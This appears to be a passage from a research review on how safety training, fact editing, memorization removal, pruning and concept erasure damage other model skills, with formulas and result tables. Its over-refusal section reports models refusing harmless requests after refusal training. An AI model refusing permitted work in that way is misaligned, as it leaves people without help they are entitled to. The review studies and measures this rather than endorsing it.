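*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* repeats the DirectRefusal training on three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Ordinary training, which can change every weight freely, again made them safer and worse at reasoning. The paper then tries LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

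B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and r is its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can alter the layer. At rank 1, each change is the product of two vectors. Rank 1 was enough to make the models about as safe as ordinary training did, while keeping math, science and coding scores close to the originals. Scores fell slightly in a few cases, such as the 14B model on coding, and the 7B model improved.

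This LoRA result is the best evidence that the safety tax is avoidable. It also weakens the explanation that short reasoning traces cause the tax, because the LoRA models were trained on the same one-line thoughts. Those thoughts may still have caused the harm under ordinary training, if LoRA kept the habit of thinking in one line from spreading beyond harmful questions.

The paper's explanation is that refusing takes only a few directions in the weights, while reasoning uses many. In a simplified linear model, it proves that the loss on the original task is at most about

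C × (extra rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the original task)

where C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing about that task, and the extra rank is whatever r exceeds the refusal task's needs. With an extra rank of 2, the limit is 2 percent of C for a task of dimension 100 and half of C for a task of dimension 4. If the theory carries over to real models, a rich skill such as reasoning should survive a small edit better than a simple one. The paper reports that LoRA indeed failed to give a good balance in a 1.5B model without reasoning training, tested on following instructions. But that model was also much smaller than the others, and nobody measured the dimension of either skill.

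Other replies change the training in different ways. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the weights most important to reasoning, and cites work in which shorter safety traces gave a better balance, which is hard to square with short traces being harmful in themselves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together. When the gradient for safety (g) conflicts with the gradient for reasoning (h), they remove the conflicting part:

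g′ = g − [ min(0, g · h) / ‖h‖² ] h

If the two don't conflict, the bracket is zero and the gradient correction changes nothing. DeepSeek's 7B model went from 65.5 to 64.8 percent on average over two math tests, two coding tests and MMLU, and the 14B model went from 73.4 to 73.8. The 7B model may have lost some coding ability, since its score on LiveCodeBench, the harder coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent, but that is only about ten problems, which is small enough to be chance. The benefit of the gradient correction is equally uncertain, since leaving it out led to only about 12 fewer correct answers on the 500 MATH-500 problems and two fewer on the coding problems.

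*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must worsen the other. The results since *Safety Tax* fit that advice better than the idea of an unavoidable trade-off.

### Over-refusal

Refusal training also makes models reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A typical example is "how do I kill a Python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

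López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda. Ideally, a model that refuses to write propaganda about an election would still answer factual questions about it. Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9.5 to 84.8 percent, but refusals also rose from 2 to 74 percent on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words or topics.

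Many such prompts resemble harmful ones only in wording. Killing a process has almost nothing in common with killing a person except the verb, so these refusals are more like the failures that "Challenger" triggered after unlearning. To test more closely related prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one harmless. In one version of the training, the model refused 32.9 percent of the harmless requests. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests of this kind to the training data cut that to 4.2 percent, while refusals of the manipulative requests fell from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

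XSTest refusals fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent when the group replaced another model's harmless answers with Qwen's own answers to nearly the same prompts. As with SafeChain on the DeepSeek model, training text in the model's own style seems to have done less damage. The new answers had also passed an automatic check that the old ones had not, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Reasoning and over-refusal in the same models

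At least two 2026 studies measure both reasoning loss and over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports no substantial loss of reasoning in three models after its own safety training method, which also limited over-refusal. Sun and colleagues give fuller numbers for DeepSeek's 7B model. Their reasoning and over-refusal results are in separate tables, but the safety scores in the two tables match to the second decimal, so both tables almost certainly describe the same models.

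| Training | Reasoning, coding and MMLU | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 61.5% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 64.8% | 47.7% | 99.0% |

Training on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning traces, lowered the model's general score by 6 percent and the share of harmless requests it answered by about a third. With SAVeR², the general score fell by 1 percent and the share of harmless requests answered fell by almost half. For refusal training, this direct comparison is clear evidence against the strong form of the claim. The harmless requests come from tests designed to provoke refusals, so the contrast looks larger than it would in ordinary use.

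The two losses also differ in kind, because a model that refuses to explain how to stop a Python process may still know how. Adding harmless examples to SAVeR²'s training cut refusals of harmless requests from 47.7 to 22.3 percent, while safe responses fell only to 96.1 percent. The refusals don't seem to extend to math. The SAVeR² model that refused nearly half the harmless requests scored 93.1 percent on MATH-500, compared with 92.8 percent for the original model.

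### Searching for side effects without a fixed test

In all these studies, the researchers chose in advance what to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead use a language model to look for differences. It reads paired responses from the original and edited models to a group of similar prompts and proposes a description of how they differ. A second language model then uses the description to guess which model wrote each response in a new set. The researchers accept the description only if the guesses pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of descriptions tried.

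The group used three collections of prompts. Persona covers traits and opinions, TruthfulQA invites common misconceptions, and BOLD asks for continuations of text, much of it about particular people and other named entities. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs:

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | BOLD (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
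| Training on reasoning traces | 108 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Ten facts edited with ROME | 41 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 0.7 | 10 |

After a version of Llama 2 7B had unlearned Harry Potter, almost all the confirmed side effects appeared on BOLD. The edited model more often left blanks, gave vague descriptions or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, as a second model ranked a response from the right model above one from the wrong model 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance.

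Wrong roles look more like the losses on same-form questions than like binding errors, because the prompts don't supply the role and the model has to recall it. An edit that makes the model less likely to name Harry Potter's characters may also make it less likely to name other people. The search was unlikely to find damage to counting or multi-step reasoning, because none of the three collections was designed to test them.

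The ten ROME edits left more noticeable traces. The edited model drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, examine the models' internal vectors instead of their answers. They run the original and edited models on the same general text and train a separate network to describe both sets of vectors with one shared list of features. A language model names the features that changed and assigns them to subjects. After RMU removed WMDP knowledge from three models, this method predicted which MMLU subjects the models would do worse on with 92 to 98 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for random choice.

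GPT-4o, asked to pick the subjects that seemed related to the removed knowledge, did much worse, so closeness in meaning, at least as GPT-4o judged it, was a poor guide to which subjects lost accuracy. This is consistent with the steep losses near the target in RippleBench, because Kassem and colleagues scored which subjects lost accuracy, not how much they lost.

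## Fact editing, memorization removal and pruning

In fact editing, memorization removal and pruning, researchers pick in advance which weights to change, as they did for the ten ROME edits that led a model to bring up Albanian politics. Because they know exactly which weights they changed, they can repeat a change at a larger scale, compare it with random changes of the same size, or undo it piece by piece, which they can't do by running benchmarks on a finished safety-edited model.

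Most of these experiments are not strictly safety edits. Fact-editing studies usually insert harmless falsehoods, often thousands of them, and most pruning studies aim to make a model smaller. Removing memorized text is closer to a safety edit, since a developer may not want a model to recite private or copyrighted passages.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Both methods treat W, the second weight matrix of an MLP block, as a lookup table. W takes a vector that represents the subject (the key, k) and returns a vector that carries facts about the subject (the value).

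Suppose a researcher wants the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME averages the key for "Eiffel Tower" over many random contexts. It then searches for a new value, v, that makes "Rome" the most likely answer while changing little else about the tower. In the simplified form given by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

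Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, but the edit also changes the output for any other subject whose key overlaps with k. The full formula therefore includes a correction that disturbs common keys less. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and edits many facts at once, balancing errors on the new facts against errors on old ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added stronger protection. They multiply the change, Δ, by a matrix P that removes any part of it that would act on the keys of facts to preserve, K₀:

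(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

This "null-space" method protects the preserved facts only approximately, although in theory the protection is exact. K₀ comes from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the method treats directions that the sample barely uses as unused. Facts unlike those in the sample may not be protected.

### Losses among neighboring facts

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts, and then asked the models about neighbors of the edited subjects. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, such a question might ask where the Louvre is. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the model still preferred the true answer to the inserted one:

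| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50 percent, so Llama 3 scored close to chance after the ROME and MEMIT edits. AlphaEdit still removed more than half of the model's margin over chance. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit test and got nearly the same scores.

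A second benchmark, ZsRE, pairs each edit with a question outside its scope. Llama 3 scored 31.9 percent on these questions before editing, 32.6 percent after AlphaEdit, 18.5 percent after MEMIT and 0.7 percent after ROME. The damage from AlphaEdit, the least damaging of the three, therefore stayed fairly close to the edited facts, which counts against the idea that edits spare semantic neighbors. But CounterFact's neighbor questions also have the same form as the edited facts, so the scores can't separate the effect of topic from that of form.

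### How many edits a model can take

The first warnings about wider damage came in 2024. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that general abilities fell as edits accumulated, even when the edits changed less than 1 percent of the weights. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that even one edit could make a model collapse. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) limited the accumulated change, which kept a model close to its original ability after 100 MEMIT edits. It also reported more damage in larger models, whereas *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found smaller models more vulnerable.

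Later work has tested many more edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Llama 3 received 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. Its general abilities held for about ten rounds and then collapsed almost entirely. With AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan found little loss up to 3,000 edits, but by 10,000 Llama 3's F1 score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) describes a newer method with which the score fell only from 62 to 58 percent over 10,000 edits, on a sample of 200 questions. With most of the older methods the paper tested, the score fell to about 10 percent within a few thousand edits.

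These collapses are weak evidence about which skills are fragile. On a four-option test, a model that gives the same letter every time gets a macro-averaged F1 score of about 10 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that their MMLU result shows that knowledge is especially sensitive to editing, but the answers of a model with that score may no longer depend on the questions. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, though they couldn't rule out a fault in the released code.

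Damage from the older methods also extends beyond the edited subject. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a series of ROME edits to medical facts severely lowered a small Llama model's scores on both medical and nonmedical parts of MMLU, while AlphaEdit left them fairly stable.

### Judging supplied evidence after 1,000 edits

A more selective loss appears in Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen 2.5 7B and then tested it on 174 facts outside the edits, all of which it had known well. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, gave a genuine update or made a false claim. The model's preference is

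M = log P(passage's alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If a model discriminates well, M should vary widely across facts and passages. The table shows how much of that spread remained when the passage made a plain false claim. The last column gives the rise in an error measure that is high when the model is often wrong when it is most confident.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Spread remaining | Rise in error measure |
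|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of matching size | 62.5% | 98% | 0.005 |
| LoRA edits, cautious settings | 62.75% | 64% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT edits | 60.5% | 62% | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit edits | 27.5% | 53% | 0.164 |

The unedited model scored 62.75 percent on MMLU, so the cautious LoRA edits did not lower its score. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 percent, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, so a loss of a point or two could have gone undetected. AlphaEdit lowered the model's MMLU score to chance, so the other scores for AlphaEdit are uninformative.

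As a control, Anand added random changes of the same size to the same layers, and they did almost no harm. Noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.25 percent raised the error measure by only 0.088, less than MEMIT did. The damage must therefore come from what the edits write into the weights, not just from the size of the changes. Anand also applied MEMIT's changes to its five layers one at a time. Each had almost no effect alone, but leaving out any one of them removed about half of the damage.

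With three competing documents in the prompt, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 59.2 percent to 45.4 percent after editing with MEMIT and to 47.1 percent after editing with LoRA. Every question in that test included misleading documents, so the losses would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the effect varied threefold depending on the order of the edits.

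Weighing a passage against memory depends on handling information in the prompt, though it isn't binding or counting. Scores on neighboring facts looked normal throughout, which resembles the pattern the strong form predicts. But those scores also looked normal in models whose MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance, so they are poor evidence that the neighboring facts were unharmed.

### A model trained on rings

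Real language models learn from text too varied for anyone to know exactly which facts depend on which. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by training a two-layer model on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. Each training sentence stated which entity lay one to four places from another in a given ring and direction.

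After training, the model could recall the facts it had seen, work out a relation from its reverse, and combine two steps it had never seen together. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors for the entities, the vectors formed rings too.

They then edited one fact at a time. Some edits corrected a model's mistake, while others replaced a correct answer with one up to four places away on the ring. The table gives the percentage points lost on rings that were neither targeted by the edit nor used as facts to preserve. PMET is another successor to ROME.

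| Method | Recall after a correction | Combining after a correction | Recall after a four-place error | Combining after a four-place error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 31.7 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 10.5 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 7.0 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 4.6 | 52.7 | 59.0 |

Combining two steps suffered more than recall in every column, but lost recall is enough to explain nearly all of that damage, so the difference gives little support to the claim about structural skills. A two-step question requires two successful lookups. If corrections had damaged only the lookups, independently of each other, the share of correct two-step answers would have fallen by about 40 percent with ROME, 13 percent with MEMIT, 8 percent with AlphaEdit and 4 percent with PMET. The actual relative drops were about 36, 12, 8 and 5 percent. Working out a relation from its reverse,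 which takes only one step, suffered almost exactly as much as recall.

ROME also did about equal damage to the edited ring and to the other rings. This doesn't show that closeness is irrelevant, because all three rings contain the same entities. The model also had only 24 dimensions to represent 2,048 entities.

Nishi and colleagues call the underlying damage "representation shattering". The edits distorted the ring of internal vectors, and the more the distances between entities changed, the more accuracy fell (r² = 0.905). In the model edited with ROME, moving an answer one place along the ring reduced recall by less than 2 points, while moving it two places reduced recall by about 67.

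Milder damage appeared in Llama 3 8B when MEMIT was used to insert false answers about the calendar, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false answers went from one month off to three, the ring formed by the vectors for the months lost its shape, and scores on a general exam gradually fell. The effect of an edit therefore depends partly on how far the new answer is from the old one, which a count of edits doesn't capture.

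### Removing memorized text by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to recite training passages word for word. They tested OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, and measured many more skills before and after the edit than most unlearning studies do.

The method uses the curvature of the loss (the model's prediction error). Curvature is high along a direction in the weights if a small step in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. A memorized passage may depend heavily on a few directions, but other passages depend on different ones, so each of these directions has little curvature when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that the model uses for all kinds of text keep their curvature in the average, so low average curvature is a sign of narrow use.

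The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At a chosen weight matrix W, record each input vector *a* and the gradient *g* at the output. Average the products *aaᵀ* into a matrix A and the products *ggᵀ* into a matrix G.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Those of A (vⱼ) are the main directions of the inputs, and those of G (uᵢ) are the main directions of the gradients. Their eigenvalues, μⱼ and λᵢ, measure how strong each direction is.
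3. Rewrite W as a sum of simple pieces, W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The average curvature along each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation needs no forget set, although they used memorized passages to choose the layers.

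Exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent on memorized training passages and from 99.9 to 16.1 percent on famous quotations. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other skills varied widely:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (stored facts) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (stored facts) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
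| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Colored objects | 58.4% | 58.0% | 99% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

### Fragile counting and sturdy binding

The edit had different effects on skills that the claim about structural damage groups together. The counting score fell by more than a third, a larger proportional drop than on either test of stored facts. The score on the colored-objects test, the closest text equivalent of the green banana and the brown dog, barely changed. Each of these tests appears to have 250 questions, which would mean the model answered 57 fewer questions correctly on counting and one fewer on colored objects. The small gains in logic could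 be due to chance.

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original model and correctly matched three cities to their numbers of sheep (20, 80 and 160). Its only error was in the addition, where it gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

To explain the split, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each task activates the high- and low-curvature directions. Arithmetic and recall of stored facts relied more on the low-curvature directions, as recitation does. Boolean logic and answering questions from a supplied fact relied more on the high-curvature directions, which the edit keeps. The edit's effect on stored facts also varied with how common they are. Accuracy in naming each country's largest city changed little, while accuracy in matching executives to the companies they run fell by 78 percent.

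How widely the model uses a direction therefore seems to matter more than whether the task involves combining parts. It is less clear why arithmetic needs narrow directions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized particular sums, or may have precise machinery for arithmetic that it rarely uses for other text. The text used to measure curvature could also matter, since a sample with more arithmetic might have given those directions higher curvature and protected them.

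Other tests that seem to show robustness are less useful. One asks the model to track objects as people swap them, which is a good test of relations. Scores hardly changed after the edit, but the original model got only 34.8, 20.4 and 15.2 percent with three, five and seven objects, about what guessing would give. The edit also changed only MLP weights, so if the model matches colors with objects mainly through attention, this experiment wouldn't show how fragile that matching is.

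A follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), points out that this type of edit can't delete selected information precisely enough for unlearning. It removes whatever the model uses narrowly, whether harmful or not.

### Pruning a model to make it smaller

Pruning studies can compare skills at the same sparsity, the share of weights set to zero. In 2023, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that stored facts were the first to go. They measured how much they could prune before accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value:

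| Task | Sparsity tolerated |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA from memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions from memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a source text | 60% |
| Answering from a text that contradicts memory | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

The contradiction test is especially informative because the model can't pass it by remembering the true answer. The curvature edit also damaged stored facts more than answers drawn from a supplied text.

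Pruning can damage long calculations much more than logic. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) set half the weights of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model to zero. Its score on AIME, a math competition, fell from 65.6 to 23.3 percent, while its logic score fell from 79.8 to 71.6 and its score on ordering events in time fell from 99.9 to 97.6. On MuSiQue, which requires the model to chain facts from memory, exact answers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent.

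They conclude that removing weights harms stored knowledge more than reasoning. The results on the logic and time tests fit that conclusion, but the AIME score fell by 64 percent, more than the 50 percent drop on MuSiQue. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar exception for Qwen3 8B. At 70 percent sparsity, its GSM8K score fell from 87.6 to 28.1 percent, while recall of facts declined more gradually. In one example, the model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but skipped a step of the problem.

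Some pruned models also fail to finish their answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned DeepSeek models that reached the right answer and then kept reasoning until they hit the length limit. The answers they finished were mostly correct, although the models may be more likely to finish easier problems. In the 7B model at 50 percent sparsity, raising the length limit cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5 to 12.5 percent but hardly changed accuracy on AIME 2025, so failure to stop can't account for the whole loss of accuracy.

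Pruning methods can also cause different amounts of damage at the same sparsity. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B at 10 percent sparsity scored 71.5 percent on GSM8K when the researchers chose what to remove by testing its effect on the model, and 59.5 percent when they used Wanda, a standard pruning method. At 20 percent sparsity, Wanda did better. A fragility ranking from one pruning method may therefore not apply to another.

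### Pruning as unlearning

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes pruning methods that delete neurons linked to private information or a particular skill, and notes that the methods' effect on a model's overall abilities was still unknown. Later work on memorized text mostly checks general language performance. For instance, *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning all layers removed more memorized text than pruning selected layers, but that pruning only the deeper layers raised perplexity less.

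*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares targeted and random pruning of attention heads. After the researchers removed heads that seemed redundant, GPT-2 XL could recite 473 memorized sequences. Removing random heads instead lowered the count to 330 but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 146.8. Targeted pruning preserved performance on the benchmark the researchers had used to choose the heads, so that result doesn't show that other skills survived.

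The best comparison of skills after such an edit comes from Balanced Subnet, a baseline in Merullo and colleagues' study. It learns which individual MLP weights to zero so that the model fails on a forget set of memorized passages but still predicts ordinary text. Recitation of similar passages fell to 6 percent. TriviaQA scores fell only from 78.0 to 76.6 percent and multistep arithmetic from 29.2 to 27.2, but counting fell from 62.4 to 45.6. The colored-objects score rose from 58.4 to 59.2.

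Of these edits, this one comes closest to supporting the strong form of the claim, since the model's counting score fell by 27 percent and its recall of stored trivia by only about 2 percent. But trivia isn't closely related to memorized passages. Recitation of famous quotations, which are more closely related, fell by 40 percent, although a developer might welcome that loss. The pruned model also sometimes wrote "measure measure measure" instead of normal text, so some of its counting errors may have been garbled answers.

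## Compound tasks and task difficulty as an explanation

Structural skills may suffer after a safety edit simply because they are hard. To draw a green banana and a brown dog, a model has to produce both objects and give each its color, and the image is wrong if any of these steps fails. Drawing a banana alone involves fewer steps. If an edit weakens the whole model slightly, the model will fail on the harder prompt first, even if the edit does no particular damage to binding, the ability to match each color to its object.

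### The product model

The simplest version of this explanation treats a task as k parts that succeed or fail independently. If each part succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qᵏ. When an edit cuts q by a share d, the relative drop in the score is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If d is 5 percent, a one-part task loses 5 percent of its score, a three-part task 14 percent and a five-part task 23 percent. The starting value of q cancels out, so for a given d the relative drop depends only on the number of parts.

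Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used similar reasoning to explain how models learn to combine concepts. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving out some combinations. The ability to draw a small blue triangle, one of the missing combinations, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass through the data, after the model finally learned to control color. If a model has probability p of learning each of n basic abilities at every step, the probability that it has all of them by step t is

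(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

This formula assumes that a model never loses an ability, so it can't describe an edit directly. The group also scored each picture by multiplying three classifiers' probabilities for shape, color and size, so some of the multiplicative pattern comes from the scoring method itself.

### Two objects after ESD and UCE

GenEval offers a simple test of the product model because its single-object and two-object prompts draw on the same list of objects. In the results of Komaei Koma and colleagues, ESD reduced single-object accuracy slightly, from 0.925 to 0.903. From this, the product model predicts a drop of about 5 percent on two objects, but the actual drop was 31.7 percent (from 0.351 to 0.240). A two-object prompt would need about 16 parts for the model to predict a drop that large. The model can't explain UCE's results with any number of parts, because single-object accuracy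 rose slightly while two-object accuracy fell by 23.7 percent.

Independence fails even before the edit. If the two objects were independent, the original model would draw both about 86 percent of the time (0.925²), not 35 percent. Putting two objects in one picture must be difficult in itself, which an extra factor can represent:

two-object score = (single-object score)² × r

The value of r is 0.41 for the original model, 0.29 after ESD and 0.31 after UCE. Both edits therefore reduced the model's ability to combine objects by about a quarter, while its ability to draw each object alone hardly changed.

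The loss on pairs may also explain much of the damage to position. Position prompts need both objects too, so ESD's loss on pairs should lower the position score by about as much, and that score did fall by 30.8 percent. With UCE, the position score fell by 38.5 percent, more than the 23.7 percent loss on pairs, but the difference is only about two pictures out of 400.

On the larger T2I-CompBench++, the 2D position score fell by 26 percent with ESD and 22 percent with UCE, again close to the losses on pairs. With ACE, however, 2D position fell by 31 percent, while accuracy on GenEval's two-object prompts fell by only 2 percent. Nine of the edited models with GenEval scores can still draw single objects reliably. In four of them, 2D position fell by more than two-object accuracy, and in the other five it fell by less or rose.

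### Allowing for ceilings and floors

Relative drops can mislead when tasks start from very different scores. A common correction is to compare scores on the probit scale. This assumes that the hidden quality of pictures follows a bell curve, and that a picture passes if its quality is above a threshold set by the task's difficulty. An edit that damages all tasks equally lowers quality by the same number of standard deviations on each.

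A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take a score of 0.98 to 0.97, a score of 0.50 to 0.42 and a score of 0.03 to 0.02. The relative drops would be about 1, 16 and 38 percent, although the underlying damage is identical. To calculate the shift from published scores, let Φ⁻¹ convert a share into its place on a standard bell curve:

shift = Φ⁻¹(score after) − Φ⁻¹(score before)

| Task | ESD | UCE |
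|---|---|---|
| Single object | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Colors | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Position | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Counting | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Two objects | −0.32 | −0.24 |

After ESD, position no longer looks much more fragile than single objects. Its shift after UCE is larger, but that figure is based on very few successful pictures. Two-object prompts still have the largest shift with both methods, and in seven of the nine usable models. For ESD, log-odds give the same order as probits.

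The evidence for a special weakness on two objects is less strong than it appears from the table. The standard errors are about 0.1 for two objects, colors and counting, and 0.14 to 0.19 for single objects and position. ESD's shift on two objects exceeds its shift on single objects by only about one standard error. The gap averaged over the nine models is 0.25, which is still just under two standard errors because all nine comparisons use the same measurement of the original model.

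The gap also depends on the starting single-object score. Ghosh and colleagues measured the same unedited model at 0.98, not 0.925. From 0.98, a drop of 2.4 percent would be a shift of 0.34, as large as ESD's shift on two objects. This objection is weaker for UCE and AdvUnlearn because neither lowered single-object accuracy, yet AdvUnlearn lowered two-object accuracy by 43 percent.

The probit model assumes that quality varies by the same amount in every task and that the edit lowers it evenly, without ruining some prompts and sparing others. Separate results for each prompt would show whether the drop is even.

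### Easy prompts that fail

General damage could produce the pattern that the strong form of the claim describes. A prompt for a tiger has one part, and the original model almost always gets it right. Under either explanation, then, tigers should look nearly unharmed while pairs and positions fail.

But semantic neighbors, such as tigers when "cat" is erased, often seem to be harmed too. Erasing "cat" with Receler cut accuracy on "tiger" to 27 percent. When the same method removed nudity, the edited model still drew 94 percent of ordinary single objects correctly. The two edits had different targets, but a slight weakening of the whole model can't explain such a large drop on such an easy prompt. Difficulty may explain why structural skills suffer, but the losses among semantic neighbors need another explanation.

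### Hard to learn and easy to lose

Skills that a model struggles to learn might also be the first it loses. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes to find out which skills are hardest to learn. One set of scenes varied the colors of a sphere and a cube, another varied the angle between two spheres, and a third contained one to ten spheres. In the main experiments, the model received each instruction as a simple code, so a faulty text encoder couldn't cause the errors.

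Color binding and position reached over 90 percent accuracy with every amount of training data, from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, which the model had memorized, then dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 before recovering with 100,000. With 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, counting accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, starting with the highest counts, even though the training loss kept falling.

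The number of objects explains part of this difference. When Jeong and colleagues added more objects to the color and position scenes, accuracy with 10,000 pictures fell for those skills too. Confining the spheres in the counting scenes to a grid made counting much more accurate. But counting remained worse than the other two skills even when the scenes for all three had up to ten objects, so the product model alone doesn't account for the difference.

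The order changed when the group withheld some combinations from training, such as a particular color with a particular count. Binding generalized best to these combinations, followed by counting and then position. Color and number errors were usually near misses, such as one sphere too many, while position errors were scattered.

This second order partly matches the damage from nudity removal, since position had the largest median drop on T2I-CompBench++. But counting had a smaller drop than color there, the reverse of the learning order, so a skill that is slow to learn isn't necessarily easy to damage.

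The failures on new pairs of objects are closer to what happens after an edit. When two kinds of object had never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one or got the second one wrong. Edited models also leave out the second object, so this kind of error isn't specific to safety edits.

### Damage without a safety aim

If difficulty explains the pattern, harmless changes to a model should damage the same skills. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time, is one such change. Lee, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitQuant*, list GenEval scores for a FLUX.1 model after several methods compressed its weights and internal values to four bits. With one of them, ViDiT-Q, the relative drops were:

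| Task | Drop |
|---|---|
| Position | 53% |
| Binding two colors | 45% |
| Two objects | 34% |
| Color of one object | 21% |
| Counting | 14% |
| Single object | 11% |

Position and two-object prompts also tend to lose the most after nudity removal, and single objects the least. Such a ranking is therefore not evidence that an edit has targeted structural skills.

However, the product model fits quantization better than it fits ESD. The next table also includes a test from *BitsFusion* (2024), which lowered the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 7.5 to 2.5. The guidance scale controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt, so lowering it weakens the response to every kind of prompt without changing any weights.

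| Change | Single-object drop | Predicted two-object drop | Observed two-object drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Weaker guidance | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| ViDiT-Q | 11% | 21% | 34% |
| QuaRot | 18% | 33% | 39% |
| Q-DiT | 26% | 45% | 52% |
| SmoothQuant | 38% | 61% | 67% |

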